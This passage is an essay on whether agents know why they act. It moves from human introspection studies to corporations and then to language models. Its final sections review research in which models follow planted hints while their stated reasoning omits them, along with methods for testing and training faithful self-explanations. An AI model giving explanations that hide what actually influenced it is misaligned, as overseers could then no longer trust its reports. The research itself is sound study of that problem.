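The timing of the record also matters. Anything Ana did before Sunday is evidence of the dispositions she had on Saturday, but what she did afterwards may be an attempt to live up to what she said. A psychologist could measure this effect by asking half of a group of helpers, but not the other half, why they helped, and then checking whether friendship made more difference to the later decisions of those who were asked.

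Another test is whether she gives the same answer to different people. If she tells her friend that she did it for him and her sister that she did it purely for the money, she has misled one of them. Different answers can also be compatible, as when she tells a colleague that she had the day free, which explains how she was able to help but not why she did. An anonymous questionnaire may be a useful check, because nobody is present to please. But consistency proves little by itself, since people can tell everyone the same flattering story. Doris allows that someone may live by a story she tells only to herself, and an anonymous questionnaire would just record that story.

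Cases in which Ana corrects herself by the reason she cites are harder to explain away. Suppose she notices that all the friends she has helped this year could be useful to her at work, and that she hasn't visited a friend who is ill but too shy to ask for anything. If friendship guides her, this should bother her, and she should act on it without being told. If she did so before Sunday, that is good evidence that friendship was on standby, but if she first does so the week after, it may show only that she meant what she said as a commitment.

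To find out whether the friendship also helped produce Ana's yes, we have to look at how her response begins. If she starts to say yes to anyone who asks, then takes it back when she remembers that she barely knows the person, friendship is correcting a habit that starts without it. If she never feels a pull to say yes to people she barely knows, friendship is probably part of what triggers the habit, and "he's a friend" may be true even as a report of what led her to say yes.

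## Experiments on whether people know what moved them

Anyone who asks Ana why she helped has to guess whether her answer is true. Psychologists can test answers like hers by influencing people's choices and then asking why they made them. Anyone who denies the influence is wrong about at least one cause of their choice. The best-known experiments of this kind come from "Telling More Than We Can Know", a 1977 paper by Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson.

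### Choosing between identical stockings

Nisbett and Wilson set up what looked like a consumer survey and asked 52 passers-by which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People chose the right-most pair almost four times as often as the left-most, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked directly whether position might have had an effect, nearly everyone said no.

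This result is better evidence about the group than about any one shopper. Suppose that 40 out of 100 people chose the right-most pair. If position made no difference, we would expect about 25 to choose each of the four pairs. Position therefore explains the extra 15 or so, but we can't tell which of the 40 they were.

In another of their experiments, 81 students memorised word pairs and later named the first example that came to mind in categories such as detergents. Nisbett and Wilson expected learning "ocean" and "moon" together to make students more likely to name "Tide" as a detergent. Across eight such cues, the proportion giving the expected answer rose from 10 to 20 per cent. Nearly all the students remembered the word pairs, but they almost never mentioned them when explaining their answers. They said things like "My mother uses Tide." About half of those who gave the expected answer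 would have given it anyway, so such explanations may have been right for some of them.

Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their responses by judging what would be a plausible cause, much as an outsider would, rather than by observing the actual cause. A finer weave is a plausible reason for preferring some stockings, unlike their position on the table.

The two psychologists had looked for situations in which people would be wrong, so their results can't show how often people are wrong in ordinary life. They also admitted that their own predictions were no better than the participants' explanations. They discovered the effect of position by accident, after failing to influence people with the smell of the garments.

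Critics soon objected that Nisbett and Wilson hadn't defined the mental processes that people supposedly can't report, and that some of the supporting studies used unsuitable statistical tests. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that the stocking case has misled people about introspection. On this view, people can introspect the process of deciding, but sceptics expect introspection to reveal what caused that process. Sceptics also confuse introspection with reasoning about a decision or looking back on it.

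Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon drew a related distinction between reporting what one attended to during a task and explaining why one made a decision. The explanation requires a further inference. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) notes that people can accurately describe what they considered but be mistaken about why they reached their conclusion. A shopper might correctly report that she compared the weaves but wrongly believe that the comparison settled her choice.

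An answer like hers can report a cause, state the reason she would have invoked if something had gone wrong, or commit her to a reason in future. The stocking study discredits such answers only as reports of causes. If the right-most pair had had a hole in it, most shoppers would presumably have noticed and chosen another. If so, quality had standby control over their choices, even though position helped determine which of four equally good pairs they picked. And a shopper who says she wants a fine weave can stick to that the next time she buys stockings.

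### Hidden influences and stated reasons

Sandis (2015), in *Verbal Reports and 'Real' Reasons*, defends the shoppers more fully. "Why did you choose that pair?" can be a question about what caused the choice or about the consideration the person acted on. He thinks the shoppers answered the second question, and that Nisbett and Wilson judged their answers as if they were answers to the first. Position may have made the right-most pair seem smoother, and people may then have chosen it for its smoothness. If so, they reported their reason correctly, even though the pair was not actually smoother.

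In another of Sandis's examples, Frank gives a job to Arno instead of Maureen because he believes Arno types faster. Maureen types at least as fast, and Frank's belief comes from a bias against women that he doesn't know he has. Sandis argues that Frank's reason was still Arno's typing. The bias explains why Frank thought he had this reason, so the two explanations don't compete. Sandis thinks the distinction between the bias and the reason matters legally, because whether discrimination counts as a hate crime could depend on the person's reasons for discriminating.

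This defence requires the hidden influence to work *through* what the person believes. It seems to have done so in a 1950s study that Sandis discusses. Housewives spent a few weeks trying what they thought were three different detergents, but only the boxes differed. Many complained that the detergent in the blue box left clothes looking dirty, and some said the one in the yellow box had ruined their clothes. They overwhelmingly preferred the third, whose box had a better balance of colours. The women had plenty of time to form beliefs about the detergents before judging them.

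The stocking case is less clear. If a shopper felt drawn to the right-most pair and thought of its smoothness only when the interviewer asked for a reason, then its smoothness wasn't why she chose it. Sandis says the evidence confirms that packaging and position work by changing people's beliefs about their reasons, but the stocking study doesn't show whether the belief or the choice came first. Researchers could look into this by having some people rate the smoothness of each pair before they chose.

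Sandis deals differently with behaviour that seems to have no reason behind it. The neuroscientist Michael Gazzaniga describes jumping back before he was conscious of seeing a snake. If asked why, he would say he thought he had seen a snake. He regards this answer as a confabulation, a sincere but false account of what moved him. Sandis replies that Gazzaniga probably didn't jump for any reason, so the case can't show that he was mistaken about his reason. Sandis says the same about people who act under hypnosis.

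This reply helps Sandis maintain that people are seldom wrong about their reasons, but someone who cites a reason when she had none is still wrong. If helping from habit is like jumping back from a snake, saying "he's a friend" is a mistake of this kind. Sandis doesn't think a reason has to occupy the agent's attention, since people normally act knowingly without thinking much about what they are doing. So he can allow that Ana helped because of the friendship. But his argument doesn't establish that she did, because it assumes that the agent acted on a consideration, and the dispute about habit is over whether Ana did.

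### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues published an experiment in which people explained choices they hadn't made. *Recomposing the Will* (Hall, Johansson and de Léon 2013) describes the procedure. The experimenter showed participants photographs of two women and asked which they found more attractive. He then handed them the photograph they had pointed to and asked them to explain their choice. On some trials, he used a card trick to give them the other photograph. Participants didn't notice about three quarters of these swaps, which the researchers called choice blindness.

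Some of the explanations couldn't have been true. One participant said "I liked the earrings", although the woman in the photograph originally chosen wasn't wearing any. The researchers also found very few differences between people's explanations of real and switched choices. Hall and colleagues suggest as one interpretation that confabulation is normal and that we need an argument before we accept any report as truthful. But two reports can sound alike and have different origins, just as a witness who saw an accident and one who imagined it may give equally vivid descriptions. The similarity does show that we can't judge an explanation by how fluent or detailed it is.

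Strangers' faces may not matter much to people, so the researchers tried other choices. In a supermarket, they let shoppers choose between two jams, such as cinnamon-apple and grapefruit, or two teas, and then gave them the one they had rejected to taste or smell again. On a mock shopping site, they changed the price and memory of the MP4 player a person had selected.

They also gave people a survey of moral opinions on a clipboard, with some of the statements on a lightly glued slip of paper. When participants turned the page, the slip stuck to the back of the survey and exposed altered statements. Someone who had agreed that an action may be permissible even if it might harm the innocent now seemed to have agreed that such an action is reprehensible. The researchers then asked participants to read some statements aloud and explain their ratings.

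| What people chose or judged | What the researchers switched | How often people noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Faces | The photograph | About a quarter of the time |
| Jam and tea | The flavour or smell | Less than half the time |
| MP4 players | Price and memory | Rarely |
| Controversial issues in the news | The meaning of the statement | Half the time |
| General moral principles | The meaning of the statement | Less than half the time |

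These experiments discredit reports of causes more directly than the stocking study does, because a feature of the rejected photograph can't explain why someone chose the other one. They also bear on what people would have invoked if something had gone wrong, because here something did. If your liking for one jam controls which jam you end up with, tasting the other should make you stop and object. Over half the time, people missed that signal, as Ana does when she drives to her old flat.

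The face experiment is weak evidence against standby control, because someone who liked both faces almost equally lost little by getting the wrong one. The jam experiment is harder to reconcile with standby control. But participants had no reason to expect a trick, and their belief that they were holding what they had chosen may have kept the control from being triggered. People did notice something wrong with half the reversed opinions about current issues. In those cases, their views on the issue controlled what they were willing to defend.

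Sandis suggests that the people who explained the wrong photograph may have had no reason for their original choice and made one up because they assumed they must have had one. This is plausible for faces, which people can simply find attractive. It is less plausible for someone who rated a statement about a war in the news and minutes later defended the opposite opinion, since people usually have some reason for a political opinion.

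According to *Beyond Cortical Signatures*, a review of theories of consciousness, switching people's answers to a moral survey durably changed their attitudes. People went on holding the opinions they had defended, so their answers were commitments of a kind, but a trick had led them to make those commitments. If asked again later, they might give a sincere and consistent answer unrelated to their original view.

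### Judgements that outlast their reasons

Another way to test whether a reason underlies someone's judgment is to remove the reason and see whether the judgment changes. In 2000, Jonathan Haidt and colleagues asked people about acts that break a taboo but supposedly harm nobody. In the best-known story, a brother and sister have sex once, using contraception, and suffer no ill effects. People who condemned this often cited a harm, and the interviewer pointed out that the story ruled it out. In a passage that Sandis quotes, Haidt says that people produced and discarded far more reasons in response to these stories than to others, but rarely changed their minds. One told the interviewer "there's no way I could change my mind", while struggling to say why. Haidt calls this moral dumbfounding.

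Someone might say that incest is wrong because a child could inherit a disease. If she accepts that the siblings will have no child but condemns them as firmly as before, the risk to a child wasn't controlling her judgement by itself. She may have had other reasons as back-ups, so losing one needn't have changed her mind. But if she accepts that none of her reasons applies and her judgement still doesn't change, none of them was controlling it, separately or together. Dumbfounding is therefore evidence against people's claims about which reasons they would have invoked, as well as against their reports of what caused their judgements.

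Sandis accepts that the reasons these people gave made no difference to what they thought, but he denies that disgust was their real reason. In his view, disgust caused them to believe that incest is wrong, but they didn't base the belief on the fact that incest disgusted them, and they had no reason for it at all.

Edward Royzman and colleagues replied in 2015 that participants did have reasons, which the experimenters had discounted. A participant might doubt that siblings could have sex without damaging their relationship, even if the story says they did. Her judgement may then still depend on the harm that the story rules out. Another participant might think that incest is wrong in itself, and an interviewer who expects every reason to mention a harm could take that as a failure to give one.

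To show that a reason had no control, an experimenter has to check that the person has really given it up. The snack experiments on habit had the same problem, because some people who kept pressing the button may still have wanted the food. In the dumbfounding interviews, an experimenter could ask people whether they believe the siblings came to no harm, and consider only those who do. Those who still condemn the siblings and have no other objection are dumbfounded.

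### When people report their priorities accurately

Experiments designed to catch people in a mistake can't show how much they get right. Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*, measured this in five studies with 1,144 people in total. In three of the studies, participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent or two films, each described by nine features, such as a home's size or kitchen quality. They then rated how much they had cared about each feature, and the researchers compared these ratings with weights estimated from the choices.

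One can infer weights from choices because different weights lead to different choices. In the simplest model, a person multiplies each feature's score by the weight she gives it and adds up the results. Suppose that Ana gives size a weight of 0.75 and the kitchen a weight of 0.20. Home A scores 0.9 for size and 0.2 for its kitchen, and home B scores 0.5 and 0.9:

- Home A: (0.75 × 0.9) + (0.20 × 0.2) = 0.715
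- Home B: (0.75 × 0.5) + (0.20 × 0.9) = 0.555

She therefore chooses A. If she had weighted both features at 0.5, A would have scored 0.55 and B 0.70, and she would have chosen B. Over 100 choices, her weights become fairly clear.

People don't always add up features in this way. Some choose by a single feature, for example, or just count the features on which each option is better. Morris and colleagues found that only 40 per cent of participants used the full calculation. They argue that research in the 1970s and 1980s underestimated people's self-knowledge by assuming that everyone used it. So they also estimated each participant's method and asked which one they had used.

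| | Homes, same choices for everyone | Homes, different choices for each person | Films |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average correlation between reported and estimated weights | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.57 |
| The same, without people who used a single feature | 0.75 | 0.82 | 0.52 |
| People who identified their whole method correctly | 35% | 36% | 47% |

A correlation of 1 would mean that the two sets of weights rose and fell together perfectly, and 0 would mean that they were unrelated. If people had guessed at random, one in six would have identified the right method. The researchers also asked 147 decision scientists to predict the results for homes. On average, the scientists expected a correlation of 0.44, and only three predicted one as high as 0.80. They correctly predicted how many participants would identify the method they had used.

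To test whether participants were just inferring their priorities from their choices, Morris and colleagues showed each person in a second group all of one participant's choices, and paid them according to how well they worked out that participant's weights. These observers did worse than the participants themselves, with average correlations of about 0.63 for homes and 0.32 for films. So participants seem to have known something about their choices that the choices alone didn't reveal.

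These results concern something close to standby control, because a weight implies what someone would have chosen if the options had been different. A person who correctly says that size mattered much more to her than the kitchen knows that she wouldn't have chosen a much smaller home with a slightly better kitchen. But participants could see the features, had to wait seven seconds before each choice, and knew to pay attention to how they were choosing. Ana had none of these advantages when she said yes to her friend. Morris and colleagues also warn that people may be less accurate about social choices, where they may prefer not to know what influences them.

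People's accuracy also ranged from nearly perfect to worse than chance, and those who described themselves as more insightful were no more accurate. So Ana's confidence that she knows why she helps people is no reason to believe her.

Nisbett and Wilson could accept all of this. Morris and colleagues asked about the features in their tables, not whether it mattered which home came first. Someone could know exactly how much she cares about kitchens without realising that she favours whichever home is on the right. *Self-Interpretability* (2025), a paper mainly about language models, describes the human evidence on reported weights as mixed, with some studies finding accurate reports and others, including Nisbett and Wilson's, finding less accurate ones.

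### Interpreting oneself

Peter Carruthers holds that we know our own beliefs, decisions and other attitudes by interpreting ourselves, much as we interpret other people. He developed this view in *The Opacity of Mind* (2011), and his *Explaining Our Actions* (2025) criticises common-sense explanations of action more generally. Hall and colleagues quote his 2009 prediction that one should be able to mislead people about their own minds by giving them misleading evidence about what they have perceived or done. The card trick provides such evidence, because someone who has just pointed to a photograph and is now holding one has good reason to think she preferred the woman in it.

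Carruthers can accept that participants knew their own priorities better than observers who had seen all their choices, because someone interpreting herself has more evidence, such as how she felt while looking at a home or what she said to herself about it. Morris and colleagues acknowledge that participants might also have relied on memories of past choices or theories about themselves. They doubt this is the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films were no more accurate.

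If Carruthers is right, people have less evidence about themselves when they act from habit. Ana was thinking about a film while she carried the boxes, so she has few thoughts or feelings about her friend to interpret. A sister who has watched her help people for years might interpret her just as well. Ana may still be right about herself, because standby control concerns what she would do in various circumstances, and she can learn a good deal about that from what she has done before. She may learn more from self-interpretation about what would stop her helping than about what prompted her to help on Saturday.

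Sandis thinks Carruthers is wrong to look for reasons among mental states. The friend's need for help is a fact about the friend, not a state of Ana's mind, so she can neither find it nor miss it by introspection. On Sandis's view, people know their reasons because it is up to them to weigh considerations and decide what to do. This describes someone deciding whether to help well, but Ana can know that her friend needed help without knowing whether she helped because of it. If she never weighed anything, she can't find out by remembering what she decided.

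### One wrong answer and several different ones

Schlosser, in *Conscious will, reason-responsiveness, and moral responsibility*, observes that even if the reasons people give aren't the causes of what they did, people may still be able to respond to those reasons. The shopper who would have rejected stockings with a hole in them is an example. So a single wrong answer about what caused her choice doesn't show that the reason she gave had no standby control. But Schlosser warns against relying on this too much, because our only evidence that people can respond to reasons comes from occasions when they do. If the reasons people gave were *never* causes of what they did, we would have no grounds for thinking that people could respond to them. For the same reason, we should doubt that a consideration has been on standby for years if it has never corrected anything.

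Answers that keep changing are a more serious problem than one wrong answer. If friendship controls Ana's habit, it should come to mind fairly reliably when someone asks why she helps. Suppose someone asks her about Saturday three times, and she has four plausible answers: he's a friend, he was paying £100, she had promised, and she likes to keep fit. Assume that if friendship controls her habit, she cites it 80 per cent of the time and otherwise picks one of the other three at random. If none of the four controls it, assume she picks one of them at random each time.

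| Her three answers | Chance if friendship controls the habit | Chance if she picks at random |
|---|---|---|
| Friendship every time | 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.512 | 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.016 |
| Friendship, then money, then fitness | 0.8 × 0.067 × 0.067 = 0.004 | 0.25 × 0.25 × 0.25 = 0.016 |

The varied answers are about four times more likely if she is picking at random than if friendship controls her habit. The consistent ones are over 30 times more likely if friendship controls it, but that figure is too high, because she may be repeating what she remembers saying the first time or always citing friendship because it sounds good. In the survey experiments, people could become attached to an opinion just by defending it once. Neither explanation accounts for her giving a different answer each time, so varied answers are harder to dismiss.

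They aren't conclusive either, since she may have helped for several reasons at once and mentioned whichever seemed most relevant to the person asking. One could ask her whether she still accepts her earlier answers. If she does, she may have been giving her reasons one at a time. If she drops each one as soon as someone questions it and goes on helping exactly as before, it is hard to believe that any of them controlled what she did.

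## Explaining groups, machines and language models by what they are sensitive to

Ana's answers are only one kind of evidence about what controls her, and some agents can't give answers. People still explain what such agents do by citing considerations, for example when they say that a robot vacuum cleaner turned round because it had reached the stairs. If nobody can ask the machine why it turned, the case for this explanation has to rest mainly on how it behaves.

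### A robot that rights bottles

In *The Conversable, Responsible Corporation*, Pettit imagines a six-inch robot with wheels, little arms and eyes on stems. On a table with half a dozen bottles, it rolls up to any bottle lying on its side and stands it upright. When all the bottles are upright, it does nothing.

Pettit thinks this is enough to make the robot an agent. It reacts to the appearance of a fallen bottle across many different stimuli, so we can reasonably say that it represents bottles as fallen or upright. We can say that its goal is to have them upright, because it acts when it represents one as fallen and stops when it represents them all as upright. And it usually does what would achieve this goal if its representations were correct. It fails only in unfavorable conditions, such as when the lights are off or a bottle is so near the edge of the table that lifting it knocks it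 off.

A photograph of a fallen bottle can also mislead the robot. There is no fallen bottle to explain why the robot moves, so the explanation has to be that it represents one. The woman who misread the timetable and ran for her bus was in a similar position.

Pettit finds it hard to say how wide a range of situations a system must handle properly to count as an agent. An engineer could widen the robot's range by giving it a standby consideration, such as a sensor that stops it from lifting any bottle within two inches of the table's edge. The sensor changes nothing while the bottles are in the middle of the table, but it still limits what the robot will do. Unlike Ana, the robot doesn't start to deliberate when the sensor goes off. It just stops, so the sensor is more like the posts beside Pettit's rolling ball.

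Pettit calls robots and animals "mute beings". Nobody can ask this robot whether it rights bottles for tidiness or to stop them rolling off the table. We could test this by wedging a fallen bottle so that it can't roll, but if the robot rights that one too, it may only be because its designer never thought of wedged bottles.

### Groups that can answer

Pettit argues that companies and other organised groups are agents in the same sense as the robot. A company keeps to certain goals, forms views about how to achieve them, and mostly acts on those views. It has a decision-making structure, which lets us predict how its views and actions would change if it received new evidence. A market has no such structure, so Pettit thinks it is only a figure of speech to say that the market believes bank shares are overpriced.

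Unlike robots, companies can speak for themselves, through people whom their rules authorise to do so. Pettit distinguishes between reporting an attitude and avowing it. Someone who says she seems to be planning to go to a party is reporting her intention, much as she would report another person's. If she stays at home, she can say she changed her mind or that she misread her intention. Someone who says "I'll be there" avows the intention. If she stays at home, she can still say she changed her mind, but not that she misread her intention, because she was making up her mind and not describing it. Without that excuse she has more to lose by breaking her word, so her word is more credible.

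Spokespeople avow a company's attitudes in this way. If its officers agree to repay a loan on a certain schedule, unhappy shareholders can't object that the officers were mistaken about what the company intended. By agreeing to the schedule within the company's rules, the officers made keeping to it the company's intention, and the other members have committed themselves to living up to that intention.

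For a group to have consistent views to avow, its members can't just vote on everything. Suppose three directors vote on whether a supplier is reliable, whether it is affordable, and whether to give it a contract, which they would do only if it is both:

| | Reliable? | Affordable? | Give it the contract? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lena | Yes | No | No |
| Omar | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ruth | No | Yes | No |
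| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

The board's votes are inconsistent even though each director's are consistent. If the supplier asks why it lost the contract, Lena and Ruth can each give a reason, but the board has none that fits its own votes. Pettit calls this the discursive dilemma. As one remedy, he suggests that members check after each vote whether the result fits what they have already endorsed, and compromise if it doesn't. This check changes nothing as long as the votes are consistent with one another. Consistency then controls the board's views much as self-interest controls Ana's favours.

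Pettit adds in a note that groups, unlike people, form attitudes only when their members endorse suitable words. That makes a group's answers more authoritative than Ana's, but companies have routines as well as attitudes. Suppose a firm announces that it chooses suppliers for their safety records, while its clerks reorder from whoever supplied them last time. Customers can hold the firm to its announcement, but safety has control over the orders only if somebody in the firm would notice an unsafe supplier and stop buying from it.

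### Testing sensitivity

Behaviour is sensitive to a consideration if changing the consideration, and nothing else, would change the behaviour. This suggests that we can test any agent, including one that can't speak, by making that change and seeing whether the agent behaves differently. For example, if we lay a bottle on its side and leave the lighting and the other bottles as they were, the robot moves.

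The test easily misses standby considerations. Ana's threshold is four hours, so she still agrees if a one-hour favour takes two hours instead. A researcher who stopped there would conclude that time doesn't matter to her, although she would probably refuse if the favour took six hours. Reducing the time to zero wouldn't reveal that it matters either, because she would still agree.

So the researcher has to make large changes, without knowing beforehand how large they need to be. He also has to repeat them, because Ana refuses only about 60 per cent of the requests that exceed her threshold. If he tries a single six-hour request, there is about a 40 per cent chance that she will agree and seem insensitive to the time it takes. If he tries three, and her responses are independent, the chance that she will agree to all of them is 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.4, or about 6 per cent.

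Back-up reasons can mislead him too. If he removed only the friendship while the £100 was on offer, that would seem to make no difference to whether Ana helped. To detect the friendship's influence, he would have to withdraw the money as well, or check how quickly she agreed.

Passing the test doesn't make a consideration a reason either. The loud bang that makes Ana put down her box would pass, and so would the position of the stockings, but both are only triggers. To tell triggers from reasons, one can change other facts, as with Pete's umbrella, and see whether the response still occurs when it no longer makes sense. This requires many tests, and even then someone could say that Pete merely has a complicated set of triggers.

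### Whether machines should give reasons

Software now helps decide who gets a loan, a job or parole, and the people affected want to know the reasons for these decisions. Many of these programs are neural networks, which adjust millions of connections as they learn from examples, so even their developers can't easily say how they reach a result. In *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018) argue that we shouldn't demand more insight into these programs than we get from people.

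Zerilli and colleagues point out that a judge who gives reasons for a sentence doesn't describe what went on in her brain. She may not know what influenced her, and her reasons may be rationalisations. We accept them anyway because they are at the right level for deciding what to do. Zerilli and colleagues draw on the philosopher Daniel Dennett's view that one can explain the same behaviour by physics, by how the system's parts work together, or by beliefs and desires. If Mary stays at home on Saturday because she is saving for a house and overspent last week, a complete account of her neurons would not help anyone understand her decision. They conclude that when software replaces human decisions, its explanations should resemble the reasons people give.

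The forms of explanation they recommend include stating how much weight each factor had and saying what would have changed the outcome. In an example of the second form, from Binns and colleagues, a car insurer tells a customer that she would have qualified for the cheapest rate if no more than 10 per cent of her driving had been at night. Saying what would change the outcome could also reveal a standby consideration. A customer who already has the cheapest rate could learn how much night driving would make her lose it, even though night driving has never cost her anything.

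Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, grants that software may be as transparent as people are, but objects that its hidden workings are different from ours. Human thinking is much the same in everyone, and we have long experience of it. Programs vary with their data and goals, and they change quickly. Hill's most dramatic worry is that an AI system might destroy humanity while pursuing its instructions in some strange way. He also worries that software will discriminate in new ways that are harder to detect, and a plausible explanation could help to conceal this.

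The idea of standby considerations makes Hill's objection more persuasive. When a human insurer says she raised someone's premium because he drives at night, we assume many other facts would have stopped her had they been true. If his file showed that he drove 900 per cent of his miles at night, she would have suspected an error. Her short explanation is enough because we can take these other sensitivities for granted. A program may lack them, so we would need to test it for them or look inside it.

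Zerilli and colleagues allow a stricter standard for software that becomes much more accurate and less biased than people, and they think the standard for both people and machines should rise with the stakes. Günther and Kasirzadeh's *Algorithmic and human decision making* goes further by identifying two kinds of situation that call for higher standards for algorithms.

A human explanation can also be a commitment. The insurer who cites night driving may take care to apply the same rule to the next customer. When a separate program produces the explanation, the explanation normally has no effect on the program that makes the decisions. Zerilli and colleagues reply to a related worry, that nobody can punish a machine, by saying that machines don't need incentives to behave well. But an insurer who stands by her reason is doing more than responding to incentives, and their reply offers no substitute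 for her commitment.

### Language models that are given a hint

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. They can answer when someone asks them why, and they are easier to test than people. Nobody can repeat Ana's Saturday without the £100, but a researcher can ask a model the same question in two separate conversations, changing one word. *Training Large Language Models for Self-Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) gives an example in which Jordan stays late to finish a colleague's report, and the model has to choose whether he did it to be helpful or to take credit. Suppose the model chooses "to be helpful", but switches to "to take credit" when the question says that Jordan *secretly* stayed late. A faithful explanation of the second answer should mention the secrecy.

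Miles Turpin and colleagues found in 2023 that a language model's explanation of its answer could leave out what had influenced it. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), the correct answer always came first in the examples the model saw, and the model then tended to choose the first answer. Its explanations generally gave other reasons for the answer, much as Nisbett and Wilson's shoppers cited quality when explaining their choices.

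Later studies tested whether this also happens in "reasoning models", which write out a chain of reasoning before they answer. In "Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think" (2025), Yanda Chen and colleagues concluded that it sometimes does. According to *Agentic Large Language Models*, when researchers plant hints about the answer, models use them but acknowledge this in only a minority of their written reasoning. *Lie to Me* (2026) cites a study in which three reasoning models were substantially more faithful than comparable non-reasoning models, although the study tested only one kind of hint.

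A language model's stated reasoning may not be false just because it leaves out a hint that influenced the answer. *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) defends this view with experiments on three fairly small models. The researchers recorded a model's answer to a multiple-choice question, asked it again with the added hint that a Stanford professor favoured a different option, and examined the cases in which the model switched. The reasoning in such a case could be faithful if the hint changed which facts the model relied on and the reasoning stated those facts. Sandis defended the stocking shoppers in much the same way.

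A hint that changed the answer was active, so these experiments can't show that a hint was on standby. But the facts that the model cites might have been on standby. Suppose the model is asked which spoon conducts heat best, and a hint makes it switch from the copper one to the steel one. It explains that metals are good conductors. If it would have rejected a hint favouring a wooden spoon, the fact that metals conduct well limited what the hint could do, even if it didn't determine the choice between the metals. Researchers could test this by making the hinted answers progressively less plausible.

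### Crediting a suggestion only when it mattered

A model could avoid omissions by crediting every hint it saw, so a good test also has to count how often it credits hints that had no influence. Zhou, Sang and colleagues (2026), in *Did the Model Use That?*, tested eleven advanced models for both errors. They asked each model a question together with a user's suggested answer, and told it to end with a line naming whatever it had relied on. They then asked the question four times without the suggestion. The suggestion counted as influential if the model had adopted it but gave the same answer at most once in those four attempts. It counted as non-influential if the model had not adopted it, or gave that answer at least three times without it. They left out the remaining cases.

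Nine of the eleven models credited influential suggestions only 1 to 31 per cent of the time. GPT-5 mini did so 71 per cent of the time, but it also credited 65 per cent of the non-influential ones, so its answers revealed little about which suggestions were influential. GPT-5.5 credited 55 per cent of the influential suggestions and 23 per cent of the others. Averaging the 55 per cent of influential suggestions it credited and the 77 per cent of non-influential ones it didn't credit gives a score of 0.66, the best of the eleven, compared with 0.50 for guessing.

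Zhou and colleagues then trained four smaller models on their own answers, correcting only the final line to match the test results. The models' scores, which had ranged from 0.49 to 0.80, rose to between 0.85 and 0.90. Training one of these models to acknowledge a suggestion in its reasoning worked less well. It scored 0.74 in its reasoning but still only 0.50 in the final line, which the user reads. After one model was trained only on users' suggestions, its score for information from software tools fell from 0.72 to 0.53.

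This training changes a model's account to match its behaviour, whereas McGeer and Pettit were interested in people who change their behaviour to match the account they have given.

By design, the test does not count considerations that are only on standby. Suppose a user suggests that Canberra is the capital of Australia, and the model would have said so anyway. The suggestion then counts as non-influential, even if it would have corrected the model had it been about to answer "Sydney". Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that information can reinforce an answer without changing it. A model that learns to say it relied on nothing in such cases is right about what made a difference, but it leaves out the suggestion that was on standby.

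### Asking what would change the answer

Asking what would have changed the answer comes closer to virtual control. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) has ten models edit a text so that their own verdict on it would change, for example from a positive review to a negative one. The study checks whether the edit reverses the verdict and measures how small the edit is, since a complete rewrite would reverse almost any verdict. Similarly, if someone asked Ana what would have stopped her helping, "if he had tried to kill me" would be true but would reveal little about where her threshold is.

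Rastogi (2026), in *Does a model's stated reason for rejecting a candidate do any work?*, tests the reasons models give for *not* choosing something. In one case, the question was which of two films had the director who died later, and a model chose from six films with short descriptions. Its stated reason for rejecting *The Hole in the Wall* was that the description didn't mention the director's death. When Rastogi added a sentence saying the director died in 2010, the model switched to that film. An irrelevant sentence of about the same length didn't make it switch.

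Across 387 questions put to three models, cases in which the missing fact changed the choice and the irrelevant sentence didn't were about 3.6 times as common as the reverse. But the effect didn't clearly reappear with other models, or when the first three had six options instead of four. Rastogi most wanted to compare this with adding the same fact to an option the model hadn't mentioned, but that comparison gave no reliable result in the main group. The clearest finding was that even an *irrelevant* sentence changed the choice more often when he added it to the option the model had named. So some of what looks like sensitivity to a reason may be a response to extra text in a particular place.

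Rastogi also found that about 32 per cent of the models' specific complaints were false, because the description contained the supposedly missing information. In those cases, the stated reason couldn't have guided the rejection in the way claimed.

Another approach tests whether an explanation helps an observer predict the model's answers to similar questions. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) proposes this as the definition of a faithful explanation, and its title indicates that models' explanations do help. The observer sees an answer, with or without the explanation, and predicts how the model will answer a slightly different question. A consideration could pass this test without having produced the original answer, so the definition allows for standby considerations. But because the new questions are close to the original ones, the test could miss considerations that matter only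 after a large change.

Testing predictions about a model's answers can expose reasons that the model only appears to use. In an example from *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026), a model's reasoning treated location as a key feature of a problem, but its answer to an altered version suggested that it hadn't relied on location much. A model trained to make its reasoning more predictive of its answers openly deferred to a planted comment about the answer to a physics question, while noting that the comment seemed physically wrong.

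Models may also have some special ability to predict their own behaviour. *Agentic Large Language Models* reports that Binder and colleagues trained one model to predict what it would do in hypothetical situations, and that it predicted this better than a second model trained on records of the first one's behaviour. Ana would need this kind of knowledge about herself to say what would have stopped her.

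### Reporting the weights behind a choice

In *Self-Interpretability*, Dillon Plunkett and colleagues gave models preferences that nobody could guess. They invented 100 characters, each of whom made one kind of choice. Macbeth, for example, chose between flats that differed in five features, including size and ceiling height. The researchers gave each feature a random weight from –100 to 100, so Macbeth was as likely to prefer low ceilings as high ones. They trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, two models from 2024, on 50 of each character's choices without stating the weights. Then they asked the models to choose for the characters and, in separate conversations, to report how heavily they were weighing each feature.

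| Correlation between | GPT-4o | GPT-4o-mini |
|---|---|---|
| Intended weights and those inferred from the model's choices | 0.84 | 0.87 |
| Weights the model reported and those inferred from its choices | 0.54 | 0.50 |
| The same, after training on examples of correct reports | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Reports from the untrained model and the trained model's weights | 0.10 | –0.01 |

The last row shows that common sense about what people like can't explain the reports' accuracy. Training on correct reports also improved reports of preferences that the researchers hadn't instilled, raising the correlation from 0.46 to 0.71 in the larger model and from 0.40 to 0.70 in the smaller one. The trained models did about as well as people do in some studies, though Morris and colleagues found higher correlations for people choosing homes.

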